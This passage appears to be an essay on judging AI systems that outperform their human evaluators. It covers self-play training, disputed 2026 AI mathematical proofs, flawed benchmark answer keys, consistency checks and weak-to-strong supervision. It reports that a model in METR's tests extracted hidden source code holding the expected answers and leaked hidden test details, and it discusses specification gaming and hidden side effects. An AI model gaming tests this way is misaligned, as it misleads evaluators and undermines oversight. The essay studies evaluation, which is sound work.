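Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed human-written problems from the second stage of training in *Absolute Zero*. One language model invents small programming tasks and solves them. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers.

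The model also gets a reward for inventing useful tasks. If s is the share of attempts that solve a task, the reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The reward is zero for a task that the model always or never solves, and 0.9 for one that it solves one time in ten. The tasks therefore get harder as the model improves, much as a Go program's opponent gets stronger in self-play.

The model did as well on standard mathematics and programming tests as similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. But "zero" describes only the second stage of training. The model could already program by then, because it had learned from human text and code.

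*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics problems whose answers can't be checked by running code. One copy of a model writes the problems, another answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from 79% to 63%. A mistake that most of the answers share is counted as correct, as it would be in a vote among Go professionals. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit and more prone to shared errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

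### Open problems in late 2026

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of mathematical problems, ranging from minor puzzles to questions that whole fields have worked on. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a test made up of 68 of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult that were still open in August 2026. A system solves a problem only if it proves or disproves the statement in Lean. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

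OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at the problems it never solved failed. If each of those attempts had had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would have been only about 3%. A few more attempts were therefore unlikely to solve those problems without a better model.

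The test may understate what the models can do, because they have to both find a proof and write it in Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by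 ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them, and some have already failed. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because they all relied on an argument with a wrong sign. It revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably much higher, since few people could have read the collection by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but says some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

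Several of the most famous claims came before or after the October release. The table gives their status in late November 2026.

| Claim | Formally checked | Not checked, or not published |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | A Lean proof | The written paper, whose argument differs from the Lean proof |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | A Lean proof of about a million lines | The 1,147-page written proof |
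| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | The original hypothesis | A readable proof |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic and OpenAI, November) | A Lean proof from each company | Full review by mathematicians |
| ω is at least 9/4 (OpenAI, November) | The limit for methods without division | The limit for methods with division |

A Lean proof establishes the statement at the top of its file, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists did this check for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. They were satisfied that the Lean statement matched the first half of the official problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. The second half, about the masses of particles, remains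 open.

A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't follow the company's written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, so the result probably stands, but mathematicians who study the paper may be reading an argument that nobody has verified. Separately, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

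The Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, chose the approach, which started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and found a substitute for the one technique that didn't carry over. Claude then supplied the crucial later steps. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof, about 17 million lines long, within a day. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

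The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a 2 by 2 table, they are ad − bc and ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no similar shortcut exists for permanents. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of it on the same day, and Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's gives a stronger limit. Three separately written checking programs have accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

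Aaronson now assumes that any proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for proofs with a Lean check of the right statement, but too generous for manuscripts without such a check, given the October withdrawals.

As in Go, AI systems have confirmed some expert opinions and overturned others. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture, and physicists assumed Yang–Mills theory was sound. The main exceptions are the value of ω and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain problems, which OpenAI claims to have disproved.

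### Where nobody but an expert can check

Even in mathematics, the proof checker Lean can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found real solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, didn't know about.

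Lean also cannot determine whether a result matters or whether anyone can learn from it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University read some of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and called them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile found that other people's work was better cited in the ones he read. They may have read different papers, but even if they had read the same ones, no calculation could settle who was right. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant.

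In most research, correctness is also a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two then unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

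The agents succeeded at the part of the work that a computer can test by running a program, but failed at the part that experts had to judge. Two papers are too few to show how often this would happen, and newer models may do better. The authors also might have preferred their own approach to a good alternative, just as professionals at first took move 37 for a mistake. The rest of that Go game showed that the move was good, whereas the main evidence about these two pieces of research is the authors' opinion.

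## Four uses of human judgement as a standard

The researchers behind two AI papers acted as judges when they rejected the agents' attempts at their research questions. People also serve as a standard for machines in other ways, and evidence against one use may not affect the others.

| Use | What people supply | Example from Go |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to copy | Actions that a system learns to reproduce | The games on KGS that trained the first AlphaGo |
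| Yardstick | A level of performance, or an answer key, to compare with | Lee Sedol's results against AlphaGo |
| Judges of single outputs | An opinion of one piece of work | Commentators' first reactions to move 37 |
| Source of the goal | What counts as success | The rule that the player with the higher score wins |

### The argument from Go

The history of Go suggests a sweeping argument against human judgement:

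1. A system that learned without human examples beat the best humans.
2. Experts misjudged some strong moves that machines played.
3. So agreement with experts does not measure quality where the system is stronger.
4. Other fields resemble Go in this respect.
5. So human judgement is unfit as a benchmark.

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero would beat the best humans is indirect. Silver and colleagues report that it beat the programs that had beaten the best professionals, but they report no games between it and a person. This kind of inference can fail, since the program trained to exploit KataGo beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. But AlphaGo Zero trained by playing itself, not by learning to exploit one opponent, so it would very probably beat people too. The Generals.io agent, which also learned without human examples, did play the strongest humans and won.

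Experts misjudged move 37, but they were right about other odd moves, including some that AlphaGo played while losing to Lee Sedol. The premise that experts are sometimes wrong does not show that their opinions are worthless.

Agreement with experts has a more basic problem as a measure. Suppose a program chooses the expert's move in a share a of positions, a better move in a share b and a worse move in a share w, so that

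a + b + w = 1

Agreement counts only the moves that match the expert's, so it treats better and worse moves alike. Suppose one program matches the expert on 50% of moves, plays a better move on 40% and a worse one on 10%, while another matches on 60%, plays a better move on 5% and a worse one on 35%. The first program is probably much stronger, but it has the lower agreement score. When a program is far weaker than the expert, it rarely finds a better move, so any disagreement is probably a mistake. Agreement is a reasonable measure then, but not once the program starts to catch up.

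Experts can be wrong in mathematics, as in Go, and a proof can correct them. Many computer scientists expected very large matrices to be easier to multiply than OpenAI's proof now indicates. Business decisions are different. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating six frontier models on 413 complex questions about executive decisions in Europe. The questions have no single right answer, but different scoring methods still produced almost the same ranking of the models, which would be very unlikely by chance. The experts found that even the best models fell short of professional standards.

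This consistency shows that the experts shared a standard, but not that the standard is right. Go professionals also agreed about shoulder hits on the fifth line. Nobody carried out the business decisions to see what happened, so the experts might have marked down a model that gave better advice than their consensus.

The evidence that experts misjudge machines therefore comes mostly from fields where their judgements can be checked against something other than expert opinion. People rely on expert judgement most in fields without such a check, where experts may be just as wrong but nobody can show it in the same way.

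Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would still be ambiguous, because "benchmark" could refer to any of the four uses.

### People as examples to copy

Silver and colleagues tested copying directly by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture for three days on amateur games from KGS. It learned to predict the human's move in each position instead of the result of a search. They gave the value term in the loss a hundredth of its usual weight to keep the network from memorising who won each game.

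| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur moves predicted, in new games | 60.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games set a new record for predicting human moves. The program built on it was also stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training and finished far ahead. A developer who chose between the two by how often they agreed with professionals would have chosen the weaker player.

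Silver and colleagues write in the main text that the human-trained network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, but the prediction errors in their data table show the opposite.

Less agreement doesn't imply more strength either. The 40-day self-play network was stronger than the three-day one and matched professionals more often, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the human-trained network and matched them less often. Agreement is therefore of little use for ranking these networks.

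The comparison is limited because the human-trained network learned from amateur games. A network trained on as many professional games might have played better, but it would still have been learning to predict the moves of professionals, who lose to these programs.

The argument from Go is therefore convincing against making copying humans the final aim of training, at least where a system can learn from results. It is not an argument against starting with copying, as AlphaGo Master and the systems that proved new theorems in 2026 did.

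### What "human level" can measure

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals. AlphaGo Zero would presumably have done the same, so games against people on even terms could not have shown which program was better. But when the two programs played each other, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Games against people can become informative again if the human gets a handicap, as in Shin Jin-seo's two-stone games against KataGo, but most fields have no equivalent.

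Tests with fixed questions have the same problem. In a common model from educational testing, a system with ability c answers a question of difficulty θ correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − c))

Suppose two systems have abilities of 5 and 6. They score 99.3% and 99.8% on questions of difficulty 0, so even a thousand questions wouldn't be enough to tell them apart reliably. On questions of difficulty 5.5, they score 38% and 62%, and a hundred questions would usually be enough.

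Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how a whole benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, loses its value in this way. They define its validity as

B = Σ_j ω_j · φ(θ_j − c) · (1 − z_j)

Here c is the ability of the best systems, and question j has difficulty θ_j and weight ω_j. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, so a question that is far too easy or far too hard contributes little. The number z_j runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it has leaked into training data. As the best systems improve, B falls and their scores become less useful for telling which of them is better.

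Human performance is a single point on a scale of performance. Comparing a system with humans can show whether it has reached that point, but not how far the system has passed it.

How a model reaches its correct answers can still be informative after scores have stopped separating models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an attempt to predict how models would do on harder questions, using only transcripts of their correct answers to easier questions they had nearly mastered. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the prediction errors grew three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

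The phrase "human level" is also vague before any system has passed it, because it depends on which people take the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give the example of a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts average about 70% and leading models 85 to 88%. The same kind of model can do worse than people on more realistic tasks. They propose to measure the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it:

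L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2, and one that a single person in eight billion can answer has level 9.9. This makes claims about different tests comparable. But no test has been given to a representative sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do, and the scale depends on those estimates. A question that no living person can answer has no finite level, so even this scale cannot rank questions that only machines can answer.

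### Errors in answer keys

People also write the questions and answers that benchmarks use, and their mistakes matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a system never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the system is right on half the questions, only about 5% of its answers marked wrong are in fact right. If it is right on 99% of them, about 83% are, so most of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key.

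Something like this happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in open-source software and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models could not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

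In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three but the description covered only one.

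OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for its model, so the share of flawed problems in the full set is probably lower than 59.4%. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show an improvement in programming.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows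 a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Part of the increase may come from correct answers that the old answer key marked wrong.

Answer keys can also accept wrong answers. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that weak tests on SWE-bench accept wrong fixes, and an audit that found flawed checks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. It also cites two 2026 analyses for the argument that hard answer keys become too expensive, or impossible, to write once models are better than the people who write the keys.

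Esposito and Zhang likewise assume in their model that the cost of new questions will rise faster than their difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. They support this with data on over a thousand professionals from a company that sells this kind of expert work. The claim is plausible, but the company has an interest in it.

But a hard test does not always need an answer key. Lean could check proofs of the open Erdős problems that Epoch AI used, even though nobody knew the answers. The errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench are a reason to do more checking of this kind and to audit the remaining answer keys. They don't show that human-written tests are useless, since people confirmed and corrected the errors.

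### Better comparisons with people

To find out whether a system can do a job that people now do, we still have to know how well people do it. The comparison is fair only if both work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and giving them the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the system.

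A sample like that shows what most adults can do, but gives little evidence of whether a system can replace a specialist. *TasteVal* (2026) is a good example of how to test that. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and compares them with 24 researchers experienced in the relevant fields. Each researcher was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same computing resources, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so the comparison is between human and AI research judgement.

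*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as the human score, so the score depends on how many people tried. The better of two randomly chosen experts ranks, on average, at about the 67th percentile of all such experts, and the best of ten at about the 91st. A system that beats the better of two may therefore still be worse than the top experts in the field.

Readers can make such allowances only if a report describes its human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of participants, their expertise, the resources they had and any important differences between their test and the system's. Under the standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

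Most benchmarks test whether a system can do a task instead of a person. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with the system's help. They would assess the quality of the joint work and whether people learn from it, keep a sense of control and rely on the system only when they should.

A system can help people do a task better even when the team does worse than the system alone. Suppose people score 60 alone, the system scores 80 alone, and together they score 75. The team scores 15 points higher than the people alone but 5 points lower than the system alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite one study in which people and AI together assessed medical evidence better than either did alone, and another in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. They also cite evidence that making a system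 more accurate on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong.

To measure such effects, researchers can assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare the average results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials.

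The obvious objection is that trials with people are slow, and developers release new models every few months. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing systems alone first, then with simulated users, and saving real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated users probably show too little of real people's bias, tiredness and variety. They would also keep testing systems alone where performance without a human matters, as with self-driving cars. They want the change mainly because benchmarks influence what developers build, and they favour tools that help workers rather than replace them. The history of Go is not evidence for or against this view of what AI should be for.

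### Judging a surprising output

A surprising output may be an insight, a mistake or specification gaming. A good score makes a simple mistake unlikely, but it can't distinguish an insight from specification gaming, because both score well.

Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process of optimisation produces both better methods and ways of gaming the reward. It favours whatever scores well, however strange it looks to people. They describe a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The robot might find a more efficient way to tidy, or it might hide things in the wrong cupboards. A photograph of the room could look the same in either case.

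Go leaves very little room for specification gaming because the score is the goal, although the first program trained to beat KataGo won on a technicality of the scoring rules.

A surprising success can also come from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. One problem required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. Someone who saw only the finished code might have thought the model had made an inspired guess.

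METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a larger problem of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

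METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, so the estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts where it detected cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
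| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

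This case shows the difference between judging how good a piece of work is and judging whether it is what was asked for. People may do the first badly when the system is more skilled than they are. For the second, METR's staff didn't have to be better programmers than GPT-5.6 Sol to know that finding the answer in hidden code was not the task. But they did have to notice that the model had done this, which may be impossible from the final answer alone.

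The example of Go therefore weakens the case for trusting a judge's first impression of a single output, but it is no reason to stop people from deciding what a task was meant to achieve.

### Where the goal comes from

AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules of Go, including what counts as winning. People chose that condition, and the program's games could not have shown that it was the right one. If the designers had reversed the sign of every result, the same training would have produced a program that was very good at losing, and millions more games would only have made it better at that.

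AlphaGo Zero was therefore better than people at reaching a goal that people had set. This is consistent with part of Lee Sedol's view, that choosing the direction remains up to humans, but it doesn't show that machines could never choose it.

Goals and means are easy to confuse because experts often treat the means as a sign that they are reaching the goal. Go players treated a visible lead in territory as part of playing well, but AlphaGo often won without one. Hospital managers might treat short waiting times as a goal when they want healthier patients. If a system makes patients healthier with longer waits, it has surpassed the managers' practical wisdom without changing their values. But it has missed part of the goal if the managers also value short waits for their own sake.

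### Whether values can be surpassed

People's practical wisdom, meaning their shared beliefs about how to get what they want, can clearly be surpassed. Yudkowsky's example is the air conditioner, which nobody in the eleventh century would have thought of. He expects an even larger gap between human and machine solutions in complicated fields whose rules people don't fully know, because these fields contain more possibilities that people have never considered.

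He may be right, but the unknown rules also make it harder for a system to find those solutions and for anyone to check them. Cooling a house is easy to check, because people who can't follow the diagram of an air conditioner can still feel that the room is cooler. With a new way to run a school system, they might have to wait decades for the results, and even then might disagree about what caused them.

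The strongest case that AI could also surpass human moral wisdom starts from history. Educated people in many societies once accepted slavery, and almost nobody now thinks they were right to. People changed their minds partly because they learned more about what enslaved people suffered, and partly because they couldn't justify slavery by any principle they were willing to defend. Today's consensus probably contains errors too. A system that knew more facts and was better at spotting inconsistencies could find some of them. Its conclusions might at first seem as wrong to us as abolishing slavery once seemed to many respectable people, but our surprise wouldn't show that they were wrong.

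This argument is enough to show that present moral opinion could be improved. But it's hard to see how anyone could train a system like AlphaGo Zero to improve it, because morality has no agreed score like the result of a game.

Designers could score actions by whether people approve of them, but judges who accepted slavery would have trained the system to accept it too. Designers could instead score actions by a moral theory, for example by how much total happiness each action produces. The system might then find surprising ways to increase happiness. But the designers would have made the most important moral judgement themselves by choosing the theory, and people who reject that theory would treat some of the system's conclusions as evidence against the theory.

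We can check parts of moral reasoning. We can use logic to find out whether two principles contradict each other, and a trial to find out whether a policy reduces child deaths. A system could surpass people at both kinds of checking, and so change many moral opinions that rest on bad logic or false beliefs. People who accept the same facts and reason consistently would still disagree, since someone who cares only about himself may be consistent too.

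The lack of a score is an objection to training moral judgement the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, but it doesn't prove that machines could never have better moral views than people. Opponents of slavery had no score either, but they gave arguments and testimony that others eventually accepted. A machine could offer arguments too. People would then have to decide whether those arguments were good, and a machine much better at arguing than they were might convince them even when it was wrong.

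## Ways to judge a system more skilled than its judges

People can protect themselves against a machine that argues better than they do by using tests that its arguments can't influence. In Go, for example, the result of a game doesn't depend on how well the machine explains its moves. But few fields have such tests for everything that matters, so judges also need methods that rely more on human opinion and are easier to manipulate.

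### Results, solvers and proofs

A judge who understands neither of two moves in Go can still compare them by having a strong program play many games from each and counting the wins. This requires only the rules and enough computing power, but the number of games rises steeply as the difference between the moves shrinks. If each move wins about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their win rates, after n games with each, is

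SE = √(2 × 0.25 / n)

A difference of ten percentage points is twice the standard error after 200 games with each move. A difference of two points takes 5,000.

Games between programs show which move is better for those programs. Even a million games may not reveal a mistake that both sides share, such as rating closed rings of stones as safe. The judge therefore needs varied opponents, including some trained to find weaknesses, like the one Wang and colleagues built to beat the Go program KataGo.

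An exact solver doesn't share the players' blind spots, but it can only handle small problems, such as Chomp or the last stage of a Go game. A program's error rate on these problems may not predict how well it plays on a full board, where other skills matter more.

Proof checkers such as Lean can handle much larger problems because they only have to check a proof, not find it. The judge needn't understand the proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

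Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the Lean statement omits the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a very short disproof even though the actual theorem is true. If the statement instead includes an impossible assumption, any conclusion follows from it, so Lean will accept a proof that has no bearing on the original question.

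Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof, which is why five physicists could check the statement for Yang–Mills theory without fully understanding the argument. But a short statement may rely on a long series of definitions, each of which has to be right. Some of Lean's conventions are also surprising. For example, if 2 and 3 are natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Two people can guard against mistakes in the statement by writing it separately and then proving in Lean that their versions are equivalent.

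Even a correct check covers only what it tests, so it is much easier to verify that a program does a task than that it does the task and nothing else. In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that writes a program to solve Rubik's Cubes. Running the program shows whether it solves them and in how many moves, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

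Human judgement still plays a part when a computer does the checking. As Yang and colleagues note, people may have written the rules, the reference answers or the test environment, even though they no longer have to assess each piece of work.

### Looking for contradictions

When nobody can check an answer, a judge may still be able to show that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. At least one of these figures is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage. The judge can see this without knowing anything about the players, but can't tell which figure is wrong.

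Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for rules which say that if some inputs have a relation P, the true answers must have a relation Q. A system f follows such a rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A single exception proves that the system made a mistake somewhere.

They first tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, letting it search 400 positions for each evaluation. Leela's evaluations run from −1 to +1, as AlphaZero's do, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score. Each change in the table should have at most a tiny effect on the evaluation.

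| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation differs by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

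Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that produce the largest contradictions, found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

These figures may make chess programs look less reliable than they are in real games. The rotation test used artificial positions, and 400 is a short search. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes other tests in which Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. For each position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

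The method is also useful where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. We can tell that this is a mistake without knowing who deserves bail.

In forecasting, they tested whether a model's probabilities for two events A and B fit together. By Bayes' rule,

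P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A)

because both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen. Suppose a model says that B has a 20% chance, or 30% if A happens, and that A has a 40% chance, or 90% if B happens. The left side is then 0.18 and the right side 0.12. The researchers took the square root of the difference, here about 0.24, and called anything above 0.2 a strong violation. GPT-4 produced strong violations on 58.8% of these questions. It is a 2023 model, so the figure says little about current ones.

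To reduce GPT-4's contradictions, the researchers told it to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations between opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. If training has similar effects, a developer could teach a system to pass the known tests without making it more reliable.

A system can also be perfectly consistent and wrong. A chess program that rated every position as even would pass all four tests in the table. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an experiment that found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered reworded questions and how often they were right. KataGo would probably make the same mistake about a ring and its mirror image, rating them equally safe. So although a contradiction proves that a system has made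 a mistake, finding none is only weak evidence that the system can be trusted.

### Learning from weaker supervisors

Finding a contradiction doesn't show a developer how to train a better system. If all the training labels come from people less skilled than the system, training might seem to bring it down to their level at best.

In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a strong language model only on labels from a weaker one and checked whether it could outperform its supervisor. It could. A model at the level of GPT-4, with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, recovered a substantial fraction of the difference in performance between them. The fraction is

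(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a strong model can improve on the weak labels it was trained to match because those labels draw out features it learned in its original training. Similarly, if a beginner marked Go moves as good or bad and made many careless mistakes, a professional could work out from the marks what the beginner was trying to do and do it better.

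This fails when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. If the beginner marks every closed ring as safe, the simplest rule that fits the marks includes the mistake. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of the process, in which the student improves at first and then stops at a limit that depends on the supervisor's bias.

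Adding more of a weak teacher's labels can eventually destroy the student's advantage, even when the student is far more capable, according to language-model experiments cited in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels. Confidently wrong labels do the most harm when the questions differ from those the teacher learned on. The paper proposes using a model's internal activity to estimate which labels to trust.

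Researchers can measure this because they know the correct answers to their test questions. If a system were more skilled than every expert, nobody would have those answers. If it disagreed with its supervisors, they couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether it had corrected their mistake or made its own.

### Amplification

Developers could instead use machines to improve the supervision itself. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presents AlphaGo Zero as a demonstration of how this might work. Monte Carlo tree search improves on the policy's quick judgement about a move, and training then teaches the policy to make the better choice directly.

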